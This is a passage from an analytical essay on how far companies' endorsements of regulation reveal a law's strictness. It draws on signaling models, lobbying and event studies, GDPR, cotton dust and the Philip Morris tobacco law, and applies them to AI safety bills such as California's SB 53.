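If the fallback costs the company $30 million, it would prefer the $40 million bill to fail. An endorsement that adds five percentage points to the bill's chances then has an expected cost of 0.05 times the $10 million difference, or $500,000. Endorsing is worthwhile if the gain in reputation is worth more than that. A company can therefore gain by endorsing a bill it dislikes when the bill is sure to pass or fail, because the endorsement won't change the outcome.

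Opposition can also mislead. A company may withhold support from a bill it already prefers to the fallback because it hopes for further concessions. Broockman gives the example of liberal Democrats who threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act in 2010 unless it included a public insurance option.

The rule is weak because it can explain any endorsement if the analyst is free to invent the fallback. Swenson reasonably complains that scholars dismiss evidence of business support as camouflage. An argument from strategic accommodation needs evidence from the period showing that a stricter law was likely, such as minutes like NAM's or a rival bill with enough votes to pass.

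### Endorsements as signals

Legislators and voters also use a company's position as advice. *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) models a decision maker who has to choose between two options and can get only a simple recommendation from an adviser whose bias is known. Advice against the bias can change the decision, while advice that follows it changes little because the adviser would probably have given it anyway. A biased adviser can therefore be more useful than a neutral one.

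In an invented example, a bill has a 50% chance of being strong. A trade association opposes 95% of strong bills and 80% of weak ones, and supports the rest. If it opposes the bill, the chance that the bill is strong rises only to 54%. If it supports the bill, the chance falls to 20%. A company known for favoring regulation supports 80% of strong bills and 95% of weak ones. Its support lowers the chance only from 50% to 46%, but its refusal to support the bill raises the chance to 80%.

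By this logic, a company's position is most informative when it goes against its reputation, as when a company with Anthropic's reputation refuses to endorse a bill or one that usually fights regulation endorses it. But Calvert's decision maker wants to know which option is better, and a surprising recommendation is not necessarily evidence about how strict a bill is. A trade association might drop its usual opposition because a bill requires little, or because it expects a harsher one.

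Arthur Lupia tested how well voters can use such cues in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance reform propositions. Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, asking how they had voted, what they knew about the details, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each proposition. Voters who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted differently.

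The cue worked because drivers could guess how their interests differed from the insurers'. Many wanted lower premiums, which insurers had an obvious reason to resist. With an AI safety bill, it is harder to guess how a developer's interests differ from the public's, because both lose from a catastrophe and the developer may also gain from rules that reassure its customers. The voters Lupia studied were also trying to work out which propositions served them, and a proposition can serve drivers well or badly without being strict.

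A company can also signal through its actions. In *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2008), Vincenzo Denicolò asks why some firms cut pollution further than the law requires. In the model, the government doesn't know how expensive a cleaner technology is. A firm that can adopt it cheaply does so early, which shows the government that a strict standard is affordable. The government then makes the standard compulsory, and the firm gains because its rival finds the standard harder to meet.

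The signal is believable only if a high-cost firm would not copy it. Suppose early adoption costs a low-cost firm $5 million and a high-cost firm $30 million, and either would gain $20 million from the stricter standard. The low-cost firm would net $15 million by adopting early, while the high-cost firm would lose $10 million, so only the first adopts and the government can tell them apart. In this case, an endorsement accompanies a strict law. Anthropic's remark that SB 53 would formalize existing practice could have been this kind of signal, but it is equally consistent with a law that requires little.

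Denicolò's signal is informative because an insincere firm would have to pay more for it than it is worth. A press release does not meet that standard, and a large lobbying budget may not either. One tally of spending on cap and trade counted the entire lobbying budgets of the climate partnership's members as support for the bill. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) disputed this, citing lobbyists who said that, at best, some of these companies had occasionally met members of Congress to ask them to leave out provisions the companies hated. Grist was arguing for one side, but the objection is sound, and it applies to political spending by AI companies too.

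A sacrifice that would make no sense otherwise is stronger evidence that a company wants the law. For example, the company might spend money to defeat an amendment that would have reduced its own obligations, or support a strict bill before anyone else thinks it can pass.

### What each model predicts

These explanations overlap, and a company can have several motives at once. They still lead to different expectations about what happens when circumstances change.

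| Reason for support | If a stricter law becomes unlikely | If the bill exempts the firm's rivals | What support implies about strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at rivals' expense | Support continues | Support ends | Demanding for rivals, with a net gain for the firm |
| Strategic accommodation | Support ends | Little change | Less costly to the firm than what it feared |
| Reputation | Support lasts while the issue is popular | Little change | Almost nothing |
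| Showing that strict rules are affordable | Support continues | Support ends | Demanding for rivals, cheap for the firm |
| Concern about harm | Support continues | The firm objects if exempt rivals are dangerous | Useful, in the firm's opinion |

Profit and concern about harm are the hardest motives to tell apart, because both can lead a company to insist that a law cover its competitors. A company interested in profit wants the law to burden small firms whose models compete for its customers but are too weak to cause a catastrophe, while one worried about catastrophe has no reason to. The reverse is true of powerful models that take no customers from the company, such as a rival's purely internal ones.

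A firm's behavior after a law passes can also indicate why it endorsed the law. *Who opposes climate regulation* (2018), a study of the European Union's emissions trading scheme, argues that firms' support may grow while such a policy is mild and that opposition may emerge as it gets stricter. Likewise, a company that endorsed an AI law because compliance was cheap should resist attempts to strengthen it, while one that endorsed it out of concern about catastrophe should support at least some of those attempts, even when they raise its own costs.

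## Lobbying records across industries

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they lobbied on, and in some reports they also state which side they took. Researchers have matched these reports with financial data to check whether the firms that ask for a rule are the ones that would profit from it according to economic models.

### Large firms and fixed costs

Most earlier studies of this kind covered one policy area, such as energy or trade. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) examine rules across the American economy and ask whether large firms are more likely than small ones to want stricter rules. They expect this because many rules impose fixed costs, which can push small competitors out of the market.

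Their model describes an industry of many firms that differ in size. Suppose a rule adds the same fixed cost for every firm, and the share of firms that sell at least *x* times as much as the smallest survivor is *x*^(−*k*), where *k* is greater than 1. In the version of the model in Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft, a slightly stricter rule then raises a firm's profit only if

firm's sales ÷ smallest survivor's sales > k ÷ (k − 1)

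If *k* is 2, a firm gains when it sells more than twice as much as the smallest survivor, as one firm in four does. The rest lose money or close. If the rule raises every firm's unit costs in the same proportion, market shares don't change and no firm has a reason to lobby for it. So under this model, support should rise with firm size, mainly for rules whose costs are fixed.

To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger needed to know what each firm wanted, but the disclosures often don't make that clear. "Worked in support of GMO labeling legislation" is clear. But one firm wrote "support" next to a resolution that would have struck down a federal finding on greenhouse gases, so it was supporting weaker regulation. Other reports contain the word "support" only because it appears in a bill's title. The two economists labeled a sample by hand and used it to train a machine-learning model. The model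 then classified more than 20,000 reports with 86–87% accuracy.

Large firms were more supportive. Among firms with the same amount of capital, one at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th. The pattern also appears when size is measured by employment or market share. It is strongest in concentrated industries, such as beverages, tobacco and apparel, and in industries where compliance costs are mainly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys.

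Capital has the opposite effect. Among firms of similar size, those with large physical investments, heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tend to oppose regulation. A chemical company may have to refit a plant that cost billions, whereas a firm whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more easily. AI developers own valuable software but also depend on expensive data centers, so they don't fit neatly into either group. I expect size to matter more than capital for a safety law, because audits and incident reports don't require rebuilding data centers.

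Macedoni and Weinberger also tested three other reasons a large firm might support regulation: to gain a say in the details, to advertise that its products are reliable, or to improve its reputation. They measured these with lobbying spending, research intensity and ratings of environmental and social performance. Each was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but the link between size and support stayed just as strong. The measures are rough, and research intensity is a particularly poor guide to whether a firm wants to advertise reliability. None of the measures captures strategic accommodation, which may be more common among large firms.

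### How reliable the labels are

The model is 86–87% accurate, so it mislabels about one report in seven. Random errors would usually obscure a difference between large and small firms rather than create one, and a further check by hand found no systematic bias.

A bigger concern is that the estimate changed a lot between versions. Of the reports the algorithm could classify in the 2024 draft, it labeled about 97% as supporting stricter rules, compared with 79% of the reports with a clear position that researchers had labeled by hand. With so few opponents in the algorithm's data, there was little variation to explain. A firm with twenty times the sales of another was only about 0.4 percentage points more likely to count as a supporter, although that estimate did not hold capital constant. The effect has the same direction under both methods, but the 12-point figure deserves less confidence.

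The draft's coding rules also exclude any firm that lobbied both for and against regulation on the same topic in the same year. Much of the AI companies' conditional support would probably be excluded too. The rules count opposing the repeal of an existing rule as "support", which is different from asking for a new one.

Firms also write their own disclosures. The draft reports that ExxonMobil favored stricter regulation in every case where its position was clear. But ECGI's *Pricing corporate climate lobbying* describes an undercover video in which a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist discussed efforts to undermine US climate legislation while the company was publicly backing the Paris Agreement. The draft's labels may therefore misrepresent what ExxonMobil wanted, even if they accurately reflect its disclosures.

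Even perfect labels would not show how strict the rules are. Suppose large firms support 62% of proposed rules and small firms 50%, a 12-point gap. If the large firms support 62% of strict rules and 62% of mild ones, their likelihood ratio is 1 and their support is no evidence of strength. If they support 74% of strict rules and 50% of mild ones, with equal numbers of each, the gap is still 12 points but the ratio is about 1.5. If those two rates are swapped, the ratio is about 0.7. The finding fits all three cases, so it cannot show whether a large firm's endorsement should raise or lower an estimate of a law's strength.

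### Unequal costs and the 2009 climate bill

In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard looks at a different source of profit, arguing that firms support climate rules when complying would cost their competitors more. The paper examines a single bill, Waxman-Markey, the 2009 cap-and-trade bill that the US Climate Action Partnership had lobbied for.

In the basic model, two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. A rule raises one firm's unit cost by *c* and its rival's by *d*. If *A* is the price at which nobody would buy the product, and the firms have no other costs, then

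firm's profit = (A − 2c + d)² ÷ 9

Raising the firm's own unit cost by a dollar hurts it twice as much as raising its rival's by a dollar helps it, so the firm gains only if *d* is more than twice *c*. At most one of the two firms can therefore gain from a rule. If *A* is $30, each firm earns $100 without the rule. A rule that adds $2 to one firm's unit cost and $6 to the other's raises the first firm's profit to about $114 and cuts the second's to about $44.

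Kennard then adds foreign competitors that the law doesn't reach. With any number of firms, a covered firm gains if

its cost rise < (covered rivals ÷ all firms) × average cost rise of covered rivals

If a law covers all five firms in a market, a firm gains when its costs rise by less than 80% of its rivals' average increase. If five uncovered firms join the market, the limit drops to 40% of the average increase among its covered rivals. The same is true if the uncovered firms are domestic firms that the law exempts, as long as they sell the same product. An AI developer that competes with many exempt firms would therefore profit from a safety law only if its costs rose much less than its covered rivals' costs, while the exempt firms would gain in any case.

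The aluminum industry fits the model well. Alcoa, which backed the 2009 bill, powered nearly 70% of its smelting with hydroelectricity under long-term contracts. Its competitor Noranda ran a single smelter in Missouri on electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

Firms don't always know in advance whether a rule will benefit them. Xcel Energy, the largest electricity provider in Colorado, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Its opposition in 2004 therefore didn't reliably indicate what the rule would cost it.

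For a broader test, Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and endorsed it publicly. The appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* reports that, by this count, at least about 35% of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it, and about a third of those supporters were electric utilities. Kennard then estimated how expensive the bill would be for each firm's competitors, using the share of them located in areas with coal reserves or heavy use of coal power.

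Firms whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure raised the probability of support by around 70% relative to the average rate. That average was low, since the sample includes thousands of public companies that never lobbied on the bill. If it were 3%, for example, the increase would bring it to about 5%. Kennard warns that the results are only correlations, and a company's address is a crude measure of its energy costs.

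A firm's own expected costs had no clear relationship with its support, which weakens the inference that a law will cost a firm little if the firm endorses it. Market share had no clear relationship with support either. This does not contradict Macedoni and Weinberger, because their model predicts an advantage for large firms only when costs are fixed, and a carbon price mostly raises unit costs. Much of the cost of an AI safety law is fixed, so their result is probably the better guide to such laws.

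The appendix also shows that receiving carbon allowances under the bill strongly predicted support for it. Rivals' costs still mattered after accounting for this, but some firms evidently had a more direct reason to like the bill. A company may endorse a bill for a benefit it receives, and such an endorsement reveals little about the bill's other provisions.

Kennard also measured how investors reacted when the House passed the bill on June 26, 2009. For each publicly traded manufacturer, Kennard used share prices from before the vote to estimate how the stock normally moved with the Dow Jones index, leaving out the last five days in case investors had anticipated the result. The *abnormal return* is the stock's actual return over the ten days after the vote minus its predicted return. If the index rose 1% and a stock that normally matched it rose 3%, the abnormal return would be 2%.

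Abnormal returns were negative on average, so investors seem to have expected the bill to hurt manufacturers, but in many industries a minority of firms had positive ones. The model predicts this pattern, but some stocks beat their expected returns in any ten-day period, and the spread alone doesn't show that the firms with positive returns were the ones lobbying for the bill. The bill still had to pass the Senate, so prices would have reflected only part of its expected effect.

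In Kennard's model, when policymakers have almost no interest in regulating, a firm that would gain from a rule stops spending on it, while the rule's opponents keep spending to make sure it stays defeated. Kennard cites the George W. Bush administration, when opponents did nearly all the corporate lobbying on the Kyoto Protocol. A lack of corporate support under a hostile government may therefore reflect the bill's poor chances more than its contents.

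### Whether large firms get more rules

*Industry Size and Regulation* (Law and McLaughlin, 2021) found no sign that states regulate industries dominated by large firms more heavily, as might be expected if those firms favor regulation and have political influence. Law and McLaughlin used a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in state rules and estimates which industries each restriction applies to. Across 81 industries in 44 states and Washington, DC, the number of restrictions had no significant relationship with the average size of an industry's establishments or with how concentrated employment was in large ones.

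The size of the industry as a whole did matter. After accounting for differences between states and between industries, 10% more workers went with about 0.5% more restrictions. Law and McLaughlin suggest that setting up regulation has fixed costs of its own, which are easier to justify for a large industry, or that large industries attract more political attention.

An establishment is a single place of business, so a national chain of small shops would be counted as many separate small establishments. This makes the study a weak test of theories about large firms. Counting words is also a rough way to measure strength, because a ban and a minor filing requirement can each count as one restriction.

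Even without these problems, the result would be compatible with large firms favoring stricter rules. A firm's incentive depends on its size relative to its competitors, which an industry average can hide. An industry of ten plants with 1,000 workers each has a high average size, but none of the plants has small rivals to push out. An industry with one plant of 5,000 workers and fifty plants of 20 has an average of only about 118, but its largest firm has much more to gain from stricter rules.

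Large firms can also ask for rules and fail to get them, as the supporters of Waxman-Markey did, because other firms and voters have influence too. Or they may change a law a great deal while the number of restrictions stays the same, as when a company persuades legislators to replace a limit on its products with a reporting duty.

### Positions on AI rules

Research on AI policy has so far compared businesses with other groups more often than developers with each other. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analyzed responses to public consultations held before the EU adopted its AI Act. Every type of group, including business, supported some form of regulation. But businesses worried less about AI's downsides and preferred laxer rules than other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

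These responses are more useful than a record of support alone because they include how strict a law each group wanted. They show how a company can honestly support regulation while preferring a weaker version than most other participants want. They are less useful for judging the leading developers, whose interests may differ from those of the many businesses that only use AI.

Federal lobbying disclosures can show how much effort companies put into AI policy. *AI Boom on K Street* (David Moore, 2026) describes a Public Citizen analysis that found more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025. Most of them represented corporate interests that wanted to influence federal policy or block state rules. But a count of lobbyists doesn't show what each company thought of a particular bill, and federal disclosures leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators passed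 the existing AI safety laws.

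## Share prices and market concentration after regulation

Researchers can use share prices to check a company's position without relying on what the company says. If a law will make a firm more profitable, investors should pay more for its shares as soon as the law becomes more likely. Researchers can also check whether the leading firms grew after a law took effect.

### How an event study works

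An *event study* estimates how much a piece of news changed a firm's share price. The researcher picks the day the news arrived and calculates the abnormal return, as Kennard did for the 2009 climate vote:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *b* is how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and *a* is their usual return on a day when the market is flat. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) estimates both from about a year of daily prices, ending two days before the event. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns for the days around the event, averages them across the affected firms, and checks whether the result is larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce.

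This total understates what the law is worth to the firm, because prices respond only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect:

abnormal return ≈ change in the law's probability × the law's effect on the firm's value

If a law would add 10% to a firm's value and a committee vote raises the law's chance of passing from 40% to 60%, the firm's shares should rise by about 2%. If investors are already 95% sure the law will pass, final passage should add only 0.5%.

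This formula measures the law's effect relative to what investors expect if the bill fails. In the earlier example, the bill would cost a company $40 million, but if it failed, the expected cost would be $75 million. The company's shares should rise when the bill passes, even though the company would have preferred no law at all. A rise therefore doesn't prove that a firm profits from being regulated.

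### The cotton dust dispute

In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decided to limit cotton dust in textile mills, because breathing it causes byssinosis, a lung disease. Mills had to install ventilation and replace much of their equipment within four years, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*. The industry's trade association, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute, fought the standard to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1981. The decision cast doubt on the use of cost-benefit analysis for such rules, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1981).

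Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, tested whether a rule like OSHA's cotton dust standard could raise the profits of the firms it covered. They used the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months around 1980, the year the standard took effect. According to the summary in *The Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, by Feroz, Haag and Raab, both cotton and man-made fiber firms had positive abnormal returns. The man-made fiber firms may have gained because cotton became more expensive, or unrelated news may have lifted all textile shares that year.

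Four years later, Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) reached a different conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, using daily returns and 17 events in the standard's history. No single event had a statistically significant effect, but taken together the events suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value, and larger cotton firms had no advantage.

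The choice of dates probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the average return of a group of textile shares varies by about 1% a day for reasons unrelated to the rule. Over the 250 trading days in a year, these random movements typically add up to about 16%, so a 5% gain from the rule would be hard to detect. The same gain on one correctly chosen day would be obvious. If the rule lowered prices by 1% on each of 17 days, no single fall would stand out, but the total of 17% would be well above the 4% or so expected from random movements over those days.

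A long window also includes other news about the rule. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980 after promising less regulation, so textile shares could have risen that year because investors expected him to weaken the standard. In that case the gain would mean that investors thought the standard hurt textile firms, the opposite of what Maloney and McCormick concluded.

Daily returns avoid some of these problems, but the researcher has to decide which days count and whether the news on each day made the rule more or less likely. The cotton dust proceedings began on December 27, 1974, when OSHA announced that it intended to write a standard (Dyer 1986, *The Cotton Dust Standard*). That left more than six years of possible dates before the Supreme Court ruled.

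A third study, Freedman and Stagliano's *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* (1991), examined only the reaction to the Supreme Court's decision and found that cotton textile shares fell. The drop was smaller for companies that had already published estimates of what the standard might cost them, probably because investors had already allowed for some of the loss.

Together, the three studies suggest a loss. The 1986 study used more precise data than the 1982 one, and Keohane and colleagues call it more comprehensive. The size of the loss is much less certain, because Hughes and colleagues thought investors expected it to be somewhere between insignificant and OSHA's original cost estimate.

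Investors may also have been too pessimistic. *Cotton dust regulation*, an assessment of the standard's results, found that complying cost much less than people first expected. Feroz and colleagues compared textile and clothing firms' revenue with their assets, equity and costs from 1974 to 1991, and found that the surviving firms became more efficient after 1980, with large firms doing better than small ones. They credit the modern equipment that mills bought to meet the standard. However, many firms left the industry during those years, and imports were rising. The study also had no unregulated industry for comparison, so it can't show whether the survivors would have modernized anyway.

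### When share prices barely move

A law can be strong even if its arrival doesn't move the shares of the companies it regulates, as happened with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* examined 35 electricity companies that owned plants covered by the law's first phase. Their shares did not noticeably fall when President George H. W. Bush announced his proposals in June 1989, even though the proposals differed a good deal from what people had expected. Nor did they fall noticeably after three other possibly relevant events in the previous year.

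But the law's acid rain program aimed to halve the country's sulfur dioxide emissions. Investors may have expected the companies to pass the cost on to their customers. Share prices, like endorsements, reflect only a law's net cost to the firm.

### Data protection and the largest vendors

Other researchers have measured what happened to markets after a law took effect. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies handle personal data, on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times in 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

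A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Across all vendors, the index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. The market was still very fragmented by this measure, but some categories were already concentrated, such as visitor statistics, where the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355. Google and Facebook accounted for the overall increase, and without them the index fell by 6%.

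About three-quarters of the initial drop in vendor use happened within a few days, which is good evidence that the law caused it. The longer-run effect is harder to judge. By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration were back to roughly their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. Sites may have relaxed their compliance because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, or vendor use may have resumed its earlier growth. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no clean comparison group, because the law also applies to foreign sites that target Europeans.

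Market leaders can also lose business while concentration rises. The two largest advertising vendors' combined share rose from 18.7% to 21.7%, but websites' total use of advertising vendors fell by 24%. Multiplying the two changes shows that the leaders' own connections to websites fell by about 12%. They lost customers because of the law in that first week, but fewer than their competitors did, which could help them later.

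### Regulatory costs and firm size

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla 2023) covers far more rules. US agencies estimate what major regulations will cost and state whether small firms have to comply. Singla used machine learning to extract these estimates from federal documents published between 1970 and 2018 and to match each rule with the industries it covered. The study compares small and large establishments in the same industry, state and year, which removes the effect of industry-wide changes in demand.

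When regulatory costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4% at large establishments and fell by 1.5% at small ones. Among publicly traded firms, profit rates rose by 1.2 percentage points for the largest tenth and did not change for the smaller half. The earlier models predict this pattern if much of the cost is fixed.

Singla offers two pieces of evidence against the possibility that regulators write more rules for industries that large firms are already taking over. Small and large establishments followed similar trends before sharp increases in regulatory costs, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. The second piece of evidence is useful but imperfect, because agencies may abandon rules for reasons related to the industry's prospects.

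The cost figures are weaker because they are forecasts, and the cotton dust standard shows that forecasts can be much too high. Singla also divides a rule's cost equally among the establishments it covers, so a shop with five workers is assigned the same cost as a factory with a thousand. The finding that regulation costs small firms $9,093 per employee and large firms $5,246 partly reflects that assumption.

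Singla also concludes that regulation explains 31–37% of the rise in American firms' market power. To get this range, Singla multiplies the estimated effects by the growth in regulatory costs over the period and divides by the actual rise in markups or concentration. This assumes that the effects stayed constant over decades in which much else changed, so the range is less convincing than the comparison between small and large firms.

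### Gains afterwards and support beforehand

Even if regulation helps large firms, their support for a rule may not reveal the profits they expect from it. Testing whether it does requires a record of which rules they supported before knowing the outcome. Keohane and colleagues make a similar point about the cotton dust studies, which measured whether firms benefited from regulation but not whether they had asked for it.

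The textile industry had opposed the standard in court. If Maloney and McCormick were right, the trade association spent years fighting a rule that made at least some textile firms richer, and its position would have misled anyone who relied on it. If Hughes and colleagues were right, its opposition was an accurate guide to the cost. The GDPR study has no data on what vendors wanted before the law passed, so it can't support the second claim either.

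Singla examines the positions companies took in comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2018. Large firms opposed rules that would affect only large firms 64.5% of the time, and supported rules that would also affect small firms 81.0% of the time. If they supported the large-firm rules the other 35.5% of the time, they were about 2.3 times as likely to support a rule that also covered small firms. Under the same assumption, a large firm's support would raise the chance that a rule covers small firms from 50% to about 70%.

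This likelihood ratio concerns which firms must comply and doesn't measure how much they must do, since a short annual form and an expensive equipment standard can both cover small firms. The algorithm also sorts comments into support and opposition, so it represents conditional support poorly. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement of the Illinois bill was unusual by this pattern, because the bill's audit requirement exempts smaller developers.

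### Testing AI laws this way

Financial researchers have applied event studies to AI products. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that stocks that benefit most from AI outperformed others, especially around major model releases, though much of the gap built up gradually at other times. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at AI news on February 24, 2026, and found the sharpest share-price falls among companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened, a result it describes as exploratory.

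Safety laws are much harder to test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so there was no daily price to study. Large listed companies owned stakes in both, but their other businesses would hide the effect. If a law added 5% to the value of a $300 billion developer, a $3 trillion company that owned a tenth of it would gain $1.5 billion. That is 0.05% of the owner's value, far less than its shares move on an ordinary day.

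The fines under the Illinois law are far too small to move the share price of a listed developer such as Alphabet, Google's parent. An event study could therefore detect an effect only if investors thought the law would change competition or lead to much stricter rules elsewhere.

It's also hard to identify the day investors learned the news. Both Illinois chambers had passed SB 315 by huge margins, so the governor's signature can't have surprised many investors. They would have learned more during the negotiations, which were partly private. Other AI news may also arrive on the same day, and *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* explains that event studies have limited ability to separate the effects of "bundled" disclosures. If a bill advanced on the day of a major model release, its effect on share prices would be nearly impossible to assess.

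Comparing many listed companies with different exposure to AI would not solve this. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) found that such comparisons around a single event can produce false positives nearly 50% of the time, when the test should produce them 1% of the time. It recommends checking whether the same differences between firms were common on earlier days. An AI law would be easiest to test after an unexpected veto or court ruling, using a listed company that earned most of its money from its models.

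## Past cases of leading firms backing rules for their own industry

Lobbying reports and share prices cover thousands of firms but reveal little about what any one company wanted or expected. Researchers know more about a few older cases, because a lawsuit, an undercover recording or a historian's work exposed what executives and lobbyists were trying to do. In the five cases here, leading firms backed all or part of a rule for their own industry. The rules range from a worldwide ban on a profitable product to a tax that Congress never passed.

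### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In August 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sued along with four other manufacturers, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Three weeks before the ruling, a Philip Morris executive had said the company was open to some regulation. After the ruling, the company spent years asking Congress to give the FDA a version of the authority the Court had said the agency lacked.

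A 1998 settlement with 46 states forced Philip Morris to release its internal files, so its reasons for seeking regulation are on record. McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* draws on about 3,000 relevant documents, most from 2000 and 2001. Executives thought regulation was inevitable and expected a milder law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

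Philip Morris also wanted people to see it as a normal company again. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) notes that the company's shares lost $83.2 billion in value in 1998 and 1999. In a poll the company commissioned in March 2001, 50% of adults viewed it unfavorably, but the figure fell to 35% when they knew it supported FDA regulation.

The company also used market research to choose its public explanation. It tested possible reasons on 12 focus groups, which found business motives more believable than moral ones. In an internal memo, the company then settled on "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages. Those may have been real motives, but the company had first tested them for plausibility, so its statements are poor evidence of what it wanted.

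Philip Morris's criticism of bills was also unreliable. In June 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it. Meanwhile, a public relations firm working for the company appears to have been preparing talking points for the bill's sponsor. Philip Morris wanted to avoid looking as if it was dictating terms to Congress.

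The files also list what Philip Morris wanted from a law, and on several points the company got less than it had asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) summarized the bill shortly before it passed, and *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) set out the final law's strengths and weaknesses.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What Congress passed in 2009 |
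|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Color pictures of the harm from smoking |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned unless FDA approves the product as lower-risk |
| Reduced-risk products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge them by the effect on the whole population as well |
| Changes to cigarettes | None that would spoil the taste or remove all nicotine | FDA can spoil the taste and cut nicotine, but not to zero |

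Philip Morris kept the protection it needed most, since the FDA cannot ban cigarettes. It also seems to have won an exemption for menthol, which the Congressional Research Service says was widely seen as given in exchange for the company's support. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. Lorillard, which made Newport, the top-selling menthol brand, opposed the bill even though the exemption protected Newport.

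The law was demanding in other ways. Manufacturers have to register with FDA, submit to inspections every two years and pay fees that fund the agency's work. But Glantz and colleagues argue that the law's procedures invite lawsuits, because FDA has to consider whether a rule is technically achievable and whether it might create a black market. Cigarettes need approval only if they went on sale after February 15, 2007 and don't closely resemble an existing product. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine how a truly new conventional cigarette could be approved. The law thus favors existing products, much as American pollution standards have favored existing plants.

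Philip Morris had about half of the US market in 2009. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38%, said they could accept reasonable regulation but opposed this bill. They feared that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead, because smokers already knew Marlboro, and its rivals would have trouble reaching them.

Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Macedoni and Weinberger cite that label when they use the law as an example of fixed costs that a large firm can absorb more easily. That explanation fits the makers of discount brands, who shared the remaining 12% or so of the market, better than it fits Reynolds, which could afford the costs. Barker points out that the advertising explanation has a problem too, because less advertising would probably shrink the whole market, so Philip Morris could gain share and still lose sales. Barker concludes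 that the industry's split "remains a mystery".

Market shares since then don't suggest a growing monopoly. Marlboro's parent company, Altria (2009), reported that the brand had 41.9% of retail sales in the third quarter of 2009. Zacks' *Can Altria's Marlboro Brand Power Sustain Its Market Share?* puts Marlboro's share at 40.5% in 2025. The law may still have helped the brand, which might have lost more share without it, but these two figures can't show whether it did.

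Barker also argues that Philip Morris must have expected a net gain, because otherwise it would have been campaigning to reduce its own profits. That is right only if the gain is measured against what would have happened without the bill. Negotiators had settled the bill's basic terms years before the 2008 election, which put Democrats in control of Congress and the White House. Glantz and colleagues think health groups could have got a stricter law by 2009 but failed to try. If so, the company's alternative to the bill had become worse while the bill stayed much the same, which made the bill easier to support.

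The law ordered FDA to require the picture warnings. A court threw out the agency's first rule, and FDA issued a second in March 2020. Philip Morris's American subsidiary challenged the second rule, and a federal court in Georgia set the rule aside in August 2025 (FDA, *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*). Reynolds had brought its own challenge in Texas. In August 2026, a federal appeals court faulted FDA for requiring eleven warnings when Congress had prescribed nine (Willett 2026). No American cigarette pack has to carry a picture now, and Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) predicts no change for the foreseeable future.

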